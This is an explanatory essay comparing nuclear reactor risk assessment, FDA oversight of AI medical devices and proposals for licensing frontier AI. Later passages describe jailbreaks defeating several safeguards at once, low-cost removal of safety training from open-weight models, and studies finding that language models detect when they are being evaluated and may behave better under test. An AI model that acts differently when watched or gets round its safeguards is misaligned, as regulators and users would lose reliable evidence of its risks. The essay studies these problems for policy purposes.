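After Congressman Morris Udall complained about the summary, the NRC appointed seven scientists, including past critics and defenders of the study, to review it under the physicist Harold Lewis. They reported in September 1978 that event trees and fault trees were sound methods and that the NRC should use them more. They could not tell whether the estimated accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the study had "greatly understated" the uncertainty.

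Their harshest example was a calculation of how often three neighbouring control rods, which shut down the reactor, would fail together. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail once in a trillion attempts (10⁻¹²). If one failure in a hundred affected all of them, the figure was one in a million (10⁻⁶). Rasmussen's team did not know which model was right, so it took the geometric mean:

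√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹.

An ordinary average would have given about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure used instead "boggles the mind". They preferred to give a range when the data could not support a single number.

The team had also studied only two reactors in detail and extended the results to about 100, although many of those lacked a safety feature that greatly reduced the risk from one type of accident. It had little data on human error, and the reviewers did not believe its conclusion that fires contributed almost nothing to the total risk. Some of the team's other errors led it to overestimate the risk. For example, it gave operators little credit for improvising, although improvisation had saved Browns Ferry.

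The study had claimed that its probabilities were accurate to within a factor of 5 either way, and the Lewis group thought this too narrow. It may seem that understating uncertainty does no harm if the central estimate is right, but it does. The study often gave the median of a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of high values. The average, which matters for expected harm, is

median × exp(σ²/2),

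where σ measures the spread. If a factor of 5 either way covers 90% of the distribution, the average is about 1.6 times the median. If the factor is really 20, the average is about 5 times the median. So a wider range raises the expected number of accidents even when the median stays the same.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, agreed with most of the review but objected to the Lewis group's refusal to say whether the estimates were too high or too low. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study probably overestimated the risk, and that if it underestimated it, it did so by a factor of less than 4. By contrast, the physicist Frank von Hippel, a member of the Lewis group, doubted that the method could ever give much confidence in a meltdown probability well below the limit set by experience.

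On January 18, 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. Staff could still use the study's method to compare accidents or designs, but could not use its probabilities as the main basis for a decision. The distinction makes sense because a comparison can be right even when the probabilities are wrong. If an analyst has the failure rate of a valve wrong by a factor of three, the risk estimates for two designs that both depend on that valve will be wrong by the same factor.

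Many staff heard only the criticism. An NRC history quotes Tom Murley, later a senior official at the agency, as saying the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff".

### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on March 28, 1979, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency water supply. The containment building held in nearly all the radioactivity.

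The accident at Three Mile Island revived the study that the NRC had just disowned. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a historical article from the NRC, describes the study as "rescued by a major reactor accident". Rasmussen's team had found that routine disturbances, small leaks and human error were important sources of risk, and Three Mile Island involved all three. The Lewis group had complained six months before the accident that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding.

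The accident provided much less evidence about the estimate of 1 in 20,000. At that rate, the chance of a core melt within 300 reactor-years was about 1.5%. At 1 in 4,000, the top of the study's range, it was about 7%. One accident made the higher figures more plausible but could not show which estimate was right.

### The safety goals of 1986

American law requires reactors to give the public "adequate protection" but does not define the term. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, describes repeated attempts to define it numerically. In 1973 regulatory staff suggested that serious accidents should occur less than once in a million reactor-years. After Three Mile Island, the NRC's outside Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards drew up a fuller set of limits.

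The advisers' 1980 proposal made several value judgements explicit. It gave two figures for each risk, a limit that no plant should exceed and a stricter goal. A plant would have to make any further improvement that cost less than $1 million for each cancer death avoided, or $5 million for each early death. The advisers also gave deaths in a large accident more weight than the same number of separate deaths, by raising the number of deaths to the power of 1.2. An accident that caused 1,000 early deaths would count as about 4,000 deaths (1,000^1.2).

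The policy that the NRC adopted in 1986 was simpler and had no such exponent. It set two numerical goals:

- For an average person living within about a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people living within about ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

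The 1975 study estimated an American's yearly risk of accidental death at 1 in 1,600, so the first goal allows a risk of about 1 in 1.6 million. That is about 3,000 times the risk the study estimated for people around reactors, although the study averaged that risk over a much wider area than the goal covers. If the estimates are even roughly right, plants meet the goal easily.

The NRC also adopted a benchmark that is harder to meet, a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Core damage frequency is easier to calculate because the analyst does not have to predict the weather or how fast people will evacuate. If each of 100 reactors only just met the benchmark, the chance of at least one damaged core in 40 years would be about one in three.

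Neither the goals nor the benchmark works as a pass mark. The 1986 policy "was not a regulation", according to an NRC staff paper, and the legal test is still adequate protection. The estimates also vary too much for a strict cut-off. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety, cites Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and the same owner. The first calculations showed an accident to be 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah, and later ones showed it to be twice as likely. A strict limit might have closed one plant and spared the other because of a difference that came mostly from the calculations. It would also have given owners a strong reason to keep adjusting their assumptions until their plants passed.

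The NRC uses the numbers alongside engineering rules, such as requirements for backup systems. If an owner wants to test a pump less often, for example, staff look at how much this would raise the estimated frequency of core damage. The NRC also uses the numbers to help decide whether an improvement is worth its cost, and the burden of proof in those decisions depends on whether the reactor is already running.

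| | Licence for a new reactor | Safety upgrade at a running reactor |
|---|---|---|
| What must someone show? | Adequate protection of the public | That adequate protection requires the upgrade, or that it adds substantial safety worth the cost |
| Who must show it? | The applicant | The NRC |
| Who judges? | The NRC, with advice from its outside committee | The NRC |
| What happens during the dispute? | The reactor does not run | It normally keeps running |
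| How can anyone reverse the decision? | The applicant can revise a failed application; the NRC can suspend or revoke a licence | The NRC can reopen the question with new evidence |

### What experience suggests

Commercial reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and had three major core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011). If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, as estimated in 1975, the expected number would be one, and there would be about an 8% chance of three or more. At 1 in 10,000, three would be unremarkable. The 1975 estimate therefore looks somewhat optimistic for the world's reactors. The comparison is rough, because Chernobyl's design was very different from that of the American plants in the study, and owners have improved many reactors since.

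Fukushima was also a large-scale common-cause failure. One tsunami flooded most of the plant's emergency generators, and three reactors melted down. Someone who treated the meltdowns as independent would have multiplied three small probabilities and concluded that all three were very unlikely to happen together.

The accident also exposed a gap in the goals. Radiation killed nobody promptly, but more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes, and neither of the NRC's 0.1% rules counts displacement as harm. In 1980 the advisers had considered a limit on the loss of farmland and water supplies but could not find a sound basis for one.

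In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules by November 2026. The order set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors and required the agency to cut its outside advisory committee to the legal minimum. It also required the NRC to reconsider its assumption that even a very small dose of radiation raises the risk of cancer. The order could not change the legal test of adequate protection, because only Congress can do that. Reviews have become faster. In December 2025 staff finished their safety evaluation of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming months ahead of the original schedule.

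A new assumption about small doses of radiation could matter more than the deadlines, because it would lower the estimated number of cancers without making any reactor safer. Lewis and colleagues had already found that replacing one accepted model of cancer risk from radiation with another would raise the 1975 estimates by a factor of 1.5 to 4. They were not biologists and declined to choose between the models.

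### Numerical limits for AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose borrowing risk limits from industries such as nuclear power. AI companies that had set release limits had defined them by a model's capabilities rather than the likely harm. A risk threshold would state a harm and its highest acceptable probability. Because risk estimates are still poor, they recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability limits, and basing release decisions on those limits. They argue that regulators should eventually set the risk thresholds, since companies would otherwise be deciding how much danger the public must accept.

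Suppose a government will tolerate an added chance of 1 in 1,000 a year that AI helps someone black out a large city. If ten groups attempt it each year, a model can raise each group's chance of success by at most about 1 in 10,000 without exceeding that limit. The developer then has to work out which test results would indicate that much help.

Researchers have begun to build models of this kind. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) divided nine types of cyberattack into steps. They asked experts how an AI model with a given test score would change the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage, and also used language models as simulated experts. They then combined the answers by simulation to get a range of estimates for each type of attack.

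The structure resembles an event tree, but the inputs are weaker. A nuclear analyst can look up how often pumps have failed, while these figures rest largely on judgement. Attackers also deliberately look for the weakest step. As in a reactor, several safeguards can fail from a common cause. If a developer has two safeguards that each stop 99 dangerous requests in 100, multiplying their failure rates gives an estimate that only 1 in 10,000 gets through. But a single jailbreak, an input that gets a model past its safeguards, may defeat both, and the person who finds it can reuse it and tell others.

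Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to using such probabilities for the most extreme risks. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster needs either a reference class, meaning a set of similar past events, such as an insurer's records of millions of drivers, or a well-tested theory, such as the one astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path. Nobody has either for human extinction caused by AI, so in their view the published figures are guesses that look like measurements. A good record on ordinary questions does not help much, because it does not show whether a forecaster can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% one. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while people with strong forecasting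 records gave 0.38%, and the groups still disagreed after months of discussion.

The Lewis group's view of expert judgement supports part of this objection. The group accepted subjective probabilities for single steps in an accident when they came from people with experience of similar events, just as experienced bettors set fairly accurate odds on horses. It advised extra caution where nobody had any experience, as with the bursting of a reactor's pressure vessel. This caution applies more to estimates of human extinction, which are at least as hard to make as those for the pressure vessel, than to estimates of how often a known type of cyberattack succeeds, which can draw on experience.

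Supporters of numerical limits can reply that a company still makes a judgement about risk when it refuses to give a number. By the rule p < B/(B + H), a company that thinks the harm from a catastrophe would be 9,999 times the benefit of its model should release the model only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000. If it releases the model without an estimate, it still acts as if the chance were that low, but outsiders cannot see or challenge the assumption. Reviewers were able to find the control-rod error because Rasmussen's team had written down its steps instead of just asserting that the rods were reliable.

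This is a good argument for publishing the steps and the range, but a weaker one for setting a pass mark. The NRC dealt with the problem by relying more on comparisons than on totals, and an AI regulator could likewise ask how much a new model adds to the risk from models already available. The added risk is easier to estimate than the total, but many small increases can add up to a large one. The NRC guards against this by also checking a plant's total estimated risk before it allows a change, but nobody yet has a defensible estimate of the total risk from frontier AI.

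## AI-enabled medical devices: how the FDA already approves AI

The FDA treats software, including AI, as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The maker usually gets it onto the market by showing that it is about as safe and effective as a product already on sale. According to MedTech Dive, the agency has authorised more than 1,000 AI devices, few of which use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. In August 2026 the FDA asked the public how it should regulate generative AI devices.

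### Three routes to market

American law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Companies can sell most Class I devices, such as bandages, without prior review. Class II devices carry moderate risk and include most software that reads medical images. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, keep people alive or could cause serious injury if they failed.

Most Class II devices need 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the drug and device law. The company picks an existing device, called the predicate, and shows that its own is "substantially equivalent". Both must have the same intended use. If the new device uses different technology, it must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the company must supply data showing that it is as safe and effective as the predicate.

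Makers of low- or moderate-risk devices that have no suitable predicate can use a route called De Novo. The FDA then creates a new category with its own conditions, and competitors can use the first device as their predicate. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes without a doctor reading them, took this route in 2018.

Class III devices generally need premarket approval, which resembles drug approval more closely than the other two routes do. The company has to provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

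Well over 90% of authorised AI devices came through the 510(k) route. It is quick and cheap because the FDA does not ask each company to prove again what others have already shown. But the evidence for the predicate may itself be limited, and a newly cleared device can serve as the predicate for later ones. If each device is slightly worse than its predicate, a long chain of comparisons can end with a much worse device, even though no single step looked important.

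### Evidence and recalls

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) reviews the FDA's public summaries of 691 devices. Nearly half of the summaries did not give the study design, and about 95% gave no demographic information about the patients. Very few reported a randomised trial. The FDA may have seen more than it published, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a device has only the summary and whatever the company tells it.

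Many companies test their software on stored images whose correct reading is known. This measures how well the software reads images but not whether patients benefit, since doctors may ignore correct alerts or trust wrong ones.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without reported clinical testing accounted for a disproportionate share. A recall can be a minor software fix, so these figures do not measure injuries. But the early timing suggests that longer trials would have revealed some of the faults.

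### Changing a product after authorisation

A drug's active ingredient stays the same after approval, but a software company may want to retrain its product every few months. The company ordinarily needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. If it improves its software often, it would therefore have to keep applying or leave doctors with an outdated version.

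In a predetermined change control plan, a company describes future changes to its device as part of the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without applying again. The agency accepted the first plans in 2020, years before Congress explicitly authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

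A plan has three parts. The first lists the changes. The second describes how the company will collect data and retrain, test and release the software, and specifies the results a new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company will control those risks.

Suppose a company sells software that flags head scans showing signs of bleeding, so that a radiologist reads them first. The original version found 90% of bleeds and wrongly flagged 15% of scans without bleeding. The company wants to retrain the software on scans from more hospitals. Under its plan, it must test each new version on 400 fresh scans with bleeding and 1,000 without. The 95% confidence interval for the share of bleeds found must lie entirely above 87%, and the interval for the false alarm rate must lie below 18%.

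The first retrained version finds 372 of the 400 bleeds, or 93%. The interval is

0.93 ± 1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07 / 400),

or 90.5% to 95.5%. It wrongly flags 120 of the other 1,000 scans, with an interval of 10% to 14%. It passes both tests, and the company can release it.

A second version finds 95% of bleeds but wrongly flags 20% of the other scans, so it fails. In a hospital group with 10,000 scans a year, 500 of them showing bleeding, this version would find 25 more bleeds than the original and raise 475 more false alarms. Some radiologists would gladly accept 19 false alarms for each extra bleed. Whether to accept them is a value judgement, which the company and the FDA made when they agreed the plan. The company has to go back to the agency to change the limits.

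The company would also need a new application before the software could diagnose bleeding without a radiologist or look for tumours. If the FDA had authorised the software only for adults, the company would normally need a new application to extend it to children.

A company that tests many versions will eventually get a lucky result. If 20 unacceptable versions each have an independent 2.5% chance of passing, there is a 40% chance that at least one does (1 − 0.975²⁰). Reusing the same test scans also lets developers gradually tune the software to them. The limits should stay tied to the original version, because if each update could lose three percentage points relative to the previous one, ten updates could reduce the share of bleeds found from 90% to 60%.

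| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval | Change under an authorised plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must someone show? | The device is as safe and effective as its predicate | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | The new version meets the plan's tests |
| Who must show it? | The company | The company | The company |
| Who judges? | FDA staff | FDA staff, sometimes after an advisory panel meets | The company, using criteria the FDA accepted |
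| What happens during the dispute? | No sales | No sales | The old version stays in use |
| How can anyone reverse the decision? | The company can reapply after a refusal; the company or the FDA can start a recall | The same, and the FDA can withdraw approval | The company can restore the old version; the FDA can act against a faulty device |

The arrangement in the last column is unusual among the regimes covered so far because the company both runs the test and decides whether its product has passed. This is tolerable when the FDA has set the test in advance and the result is a number an inspector can check later.

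### Generative AI and the two axes of risk

Unlike a scan reader, which takes one kind of input and gives one kind of answer, a medical chatbot can receive almost any question and may answer the same question differently at different times. The FDA cleared a narrow product of this kind, UpDoc, in December 2025. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that UpDoc talks to the patient through a language model, while a fixed protocol determines the medical part. Without such a protocol, testers can cover only a tiny share of the possible conversations.

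On August 18, 2026, the FDA's device centre published a paper on this problem, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. It is not even draft guidance, and the agency left open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas.

The centre suggests judging risk by how independently the software acts and how bad the consequences could be if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving neutral information, through urging a particular action and acting under supervision, to acting alone. Innolitics lists some of the FDA's examples.

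| | Milder consequences | Severe consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advising whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The FDA would look at what the software tells people. A firm instruction would still count as an instruction even if the software added "talk to your doctor". Reviewers would also consider long conversations, since a chat that begins with general information can turn into telling the patient what to do. They would count false alarms as well as missed emergencies, so a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would score badly.

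In *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a device regulation specialist compares the grid's axes to the probability and severity of harm, which engineers already use in device risk assessment. These roughly correspond to p and H in the rule p < B/(B + H). The grid leaves out B, the benefit. A chatbot that advises on chest pain is placed at the same point whether its users live next to a hospital or have no doctor within 100 miles, so reviewers would have to consider that difference separately.

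### Examining software like a doctor

The FDA is considering an approach to generative AI similar to the way doctors are assessed. Medical boards examine a sample of doctors' knowledge and skills, rather than every case they might meet, and doctors then practise under supervision.

The first stage would be a large set of tests outside the clinic. Innolitics describes ten areas to test, including recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and working equally well for patients with different accents. Testers would try to manipulate the software into leaving its permitted role, and it would also fail if it refused too many legitimate questions. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) adds that the company would fix the methods, scoring rules and pass marks beforehand. Any grader, including a language model, would have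 to be independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model.

The second stage would check the device in use or in realistic conditions. A company might choose one of these methods, depending on the risk:

- running the software on past patients' records;
- running it alongside normal care while hiding its answers from staff, known as shadow deployment;
- having trained actors play patients;
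- having clinicians judge its answers in real cases;
- a prospective study, which follows new patients and may be a randomised trial.

The comparison with doctors has limits. An exam works for people partly because human abilities are correlated. A doctor who can work out a difficult dose will almost certainly notice that a patient has stopped making sense, so the examiner doesn't need to test for it. Developers cannot assume this about a language model, which may answer hard questions correctly and fail easy ones. The exam questions may also have been in the model's training data, which the FDA acknowledges is a problem with public tests.

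Setting the pass mark is difficult too. A regulator could compare the software with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. Even if the software makes no more mistakes than the median doctor, its mistakes may be more alike than those of different doctors. A blind spot in a widely used device would affect patients in every hospital that bought it, while a doctor's blind spot affects only that doctor's patients.

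### Someone else's model

Many companies build medical products on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another firm trained. They may know little about its training data, and the developer may change the model without asking them. A device could therefore get worse even if its maker changed nothing.

The FDA's device centre proposes testing the finished product rather than the foundation model alone. It also suggests a voluntary, confidential file in which the model's developer could tell the agency about its design, training data, known failures in healthcare and plans for announcing updates. A device maker could refer to the file, with permission, without seeing the confidential details. Drug companies already use similar files for ingredients from outside suppliers. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that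 such a file would not authorise the model for any particular use.

Developers may see little reason to take part, since medical customers are a small share of their business and disclosure carries some risk. The FDA asks what would make the file worthwhile. Device makers can partly protect themselves by negotiating advance notice of updates or paying to stay on a fixed version.

### More uncertainty before sale

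The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device if the company monitors it more closely afterwards. The company might regularly repeat the original tests, have clinicians read a sample of real conversations, and watch for gradual changes in performance.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review, has lobbied for this trade since 2024. It argues that a study before sale tests only one version of the software on one group of patients, and that paying for it can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything. A company pays for monitoring only once it has customers, and monitoring can catch problems that no earlier study could have found.

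Without a shadow deployment, patients would be exposed to errors that reviewers could have caught first. Suppose a chatbot makes a serious error in one conversation in 1,000 and has 100,000 conversations a month. If clinicians review 1% of them, they read 1,000 and have a 37% chance of finding no serious error (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), while about 100 patients receive one. In a shadow deployment of 3,000 conversations, reviewers would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one such error, with no patient acting on it.

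But the shadow deployment would not catch a fault that the developer introduced a year later. The two kinds of checking find different problems, so monitoring is a poor replacement for a test the company could have run beforehand. The trade makes most sense for software in the mild, advisory corner of the grid, where a patient can usually recover from an error.

The trade also depends on the monitoring taking place, and drug sponsors have often been slow to finish their postmarket studies. Lenz thinks the FDA may need new powers to enforce the monitoring. She adds that the agency's device centre has offered this kind of trade before, in guidance on benefit and risk, but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Industry might resist the monitoring. MedTech Dive reports that AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, opposed universal monitoring requirements in earlier comments to the agency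 and called for building on existing quality rules.

### What companies and doctors told the FDA

The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the time RAPS's *GenAI* summarised them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the two axes to guide how much evidence a company needs, but opposes using them to decide a device's legal class or route to market. The Chamber wants clearer criteria and worked examples, because two companies could currently place similar products in different parts of the grid.

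The Chamber also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products around the categories instead of the risks. It would not presume that software for patients is riskier than software for doctors. The FDA has considered that presumption on the grounds that patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. The Chamber replies that information for a patient to discuss at a future appointment is much less risky than advice to change a dose today. Reviewers can account for both points by asking who will check an answer before anyone acts on it.

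On testing, the Chamber objects to the word "competency", which could make buyers think the software has a doctor's general abilities. It would have companies show how well the device performs each task and where it fails. This would make the claims more accurate, but testing tasks separately can miss failures that appear when a patient's conversation moves between them.

The American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation. Its separate, more specific framework, issued on October 13, covers clinical AI that carries out tasks with some independence. The central rule is that such software should gain authority through evidence and keep it through demonstrated performance. Responsibility should depend on who controls the software, knows its risks and can prevent harm, according to Kallur in *American Medical Association Releases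 AI Governance Framework*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that other groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools.

Comments closed on October 19. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the exercise would inform future guidance, but none had appeared by early November. Senator Bill Cassidy has released a draft bill that would let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis, and comments are due by December 1, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*.

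### What depends on a medical purpose

A regulator of general-purpose models could borrow several of these methods. It could test the product people will use, with its safeguards in place, and require developers to set the pass marks before seeing the results. Independent graders would be as useful for a coding assistant as for a medical chatbot. Change plans would suit developers who update their models often, and confidential files would let them give the regulator information they would not publish.

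The rest of the device system depends on a product's intended use. The FDA uses it to decide whether software is a device at all, and a single marketing claim can change that decision even if the technology stays the same (Legal 500, *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company*, 2026). Intended use also determines which predicate is suitable, which patients the software should be tested on and how serious an error is. For the bleeding software, the FDA can use it to tell an update from a new product. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, which makes it hard to define as a regulated product.

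Medicine also offers no standard for judging deliberate misuse. The FDA can compare a chatbot's advice on chest pain with what a competent doctor would say. But if someone asks a general-purpose model for help with a cyberattack, the regulator has to decide how much help is too much, and a panel of clinicians cannot answer that.

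## Proposals for an FDA for frontier AI and the conditions they need

A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so people who want FDA-style approval for frontier models have had to work out what a regulator would examine.

The lawyer Andrew Tutt made an early case for an FDA-style agency in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He compared black-box algorithms to complex drugs because both can work without anyone fully understanding how. Disasters had shaped American drug law, and Tutt hoped Congress could learn from them without waiting for a similar disaster involving AI.

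The idea of an FDA for AI came up at a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, asked for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" that would weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale deployment, as Carpenter and Ezell record. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted a new agency to license work above a certain level of capability and withdraw the license if necessary. That December the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published *Safe before Sale*, in which Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop looked at what the regulation of foundation models could learn from the FDA's methods, such as its inspections and its register of harmful incidents.

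The AI Now Institute reviewed the idea in August 2024 without endorsing a new agency. It thought FDA-style review would work best for finished applications, because a tester can check whether a product is safe and works as intended. It doubted that anyone could list the possible harms of the underlying general-purpose models in advance, and suggested that oversight of these models learn from how financial regulators handle risks to the whole banking system. But some of the most serious misuse needs no separate application, since someone who wants help with a cyberattack can ask a general-purpose model directly.

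### A design based on aircraft certification

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a complete scheme, modelled mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A developer would enter the process if it planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would then control each stage. The 2023 executive order used the same threshold for reporting, and no known model had passed it when *Certified Safe* appeared.

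| Stage | What the developer supplies | What the regulator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The computing power it intends to use | Whether the project needs review |
| Before training | Design, timetable, forecasts of the model's abilities, safety and security measures | Whether training may begin |
| Training | Test results at regular checkpoints | Whether training may continue, and what the finished model must show |
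| Testing | Experiments and arguments for each requirement | Whether and how the company may deploy the model |
| After release | Repeat tests and incident reports | Whether the approval stands |

The forecasts have no close equivalent in drug regulation. The developer predicts how well the model will perform at set points in its training, and the regulator compares the predictions with the results. If a model matched the best existing systems after only a third of its training, the regulator could pause the run. Developers have a reason to forecast honestly, because overestimating a model means paying for security it doesn't need, and underestimating it risks a pause.

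While training runs, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements and the tests for each. Aviation's requirements are very specific. Emergency lights, for example, must work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. New designs get extra requirements, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of these. The AI developer would run the tests, but the regulator would have full access to the model, repeat an unannounced sample of the tests, and add some of its own. A board of agency officials and independent experts would decide at each gate.

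If the evidence is inconclusive, the regulator refuses approval, and the developer cannot train or release the model during the dispute. The developer can respond to a refusal by submitting more evidence, modifying the model or proposing a narrower use. The regulator can also suspend or revoke approval after release.

Unlike a drug company, the developer would not have to show that its product does any good. Under the rule p < B/(B + H), the acceptable p depends on B, but the scheme sets it regardless of B. A model that could speed up medical research would face the same limits as one that mostly writes advertisements. The AI Now Institute wants developers to prove benefits as well, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the benefits outweigh the harms. But the benefits of a general-purpose model are as hard to list in advance as its dangers.

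*Certified Safe* defends its choice of aviation by noting that American commercial flights had caused only two deaths since 2010. That figure excludes the 346 people who died abroad in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. Boeing had concealed problems from the agency during certification, as *Certified Safe* acknowledges elsewhere, and later paid more than $2.5 billion. An AI regulator that relies on developers' own tests can make the same mistake.

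The computing threshold would also go out of date. *Certified Safe* cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. After four years, or six halvings, a developer could match a model from the original threshold with

10²⁶ / 2⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is far too few to trigger a review. Meanwhile the computing that a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, so more companies can afford to cross the line. The regulator would want to lower the threshold to catch dangerous models and raise it to keep its workload manageable. *Certified Safe* suggests several thresholds, with a simple report at the lowest and full review only at the highest.

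### A product and a firm to regulate

In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell asked what had made approval workable for drugs and whether the same conditions held for AI. They concluded that the conditions might not exist yet, but that policy and better testing could create them.

Approval works best for a product that stays the same. A drug is a particular molecule, so results from thousands of patients all concern the same product, and the law defines when a molecule is new. An AI model is easier to alter. Its developer or a customer can fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) or build software around it that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. Carpenter and Ezell doubted that anyone could say when such changes made it a new product.

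Test results from 2026 support them. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests, gave the same model scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day. The first score was with the foundation's standard software around the model, and the second was with software that used features OpenAI had designed. A regulator that had tested only the first combination would have known little about the second. It could insist on testing the finished product, as the FDA proposes for medical chatbots, but this works only while the developer controls the software.

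Developers lose that control when they publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. *Certified Safe* cites an experiment by Lermen and colleagues, who removed the safety training from Meta's open-weight Llama 2-Chat models on a budget of less than $200. Recalling a model after its weights are published would achieve little, because nobody could collect every copy of a file that thousands of people have copied. In 1937, by contrast, the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect Elixir Sulfanilamide and recovered the remaining 234 gallons.

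Some open-weight models are now quite capable. SiliconANGLE reported in September 2026 that the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi claimed its newest one scored 46.3 on an index compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis. The top model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58.

For open models, *Certified Safe* proposes that testers fine-tune the model to bring out its worst behaviour. The regulator would then judge the most dangerous version that a user could easily make, giving it a definite product to examine, but many open models might fail.

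Drug sponsors are also easy to find. They need patents, register their trials and have departments that deal with regulators. Carpenter and Ezell accepted that the builders of the largest AI models were well known. They worried more about the companies that adapt and sell those models, which often lack the access and expertise to test them properly. They also thought falling costs might increase the number of developers.

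Training the largest models is still so expensive that few companies do it. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. A regulator could easily find the companies that train the largest models, but keeping track of everyone who modifies those models would be much harder.

### Tests that measure the risk

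Carpenter and Ezell thought the lack of good tests was perhaps the greatest obstacle. Drug reviewers know where to look for harm and can measure it with ordinary statistics. AI developers relied heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. These testers look mainly for dangers they have already imagined. The test questions may also have been in a model's training data, or the model may behave better in tests than in use.

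In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. It reported that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI had also checked 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty scoring that rejected correct answers. The research group Epoch AI later rated the test "flawed". Seeing the problems in advance makes a model look more capable than it is, while this kind of faulty scoring makes it look less capable. A safety regulator should worry more about the faulty scoring, because it could lead the regulator to approve a model with a dangerous ability that the test missed.

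Models can also often detect when someone is testing them. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

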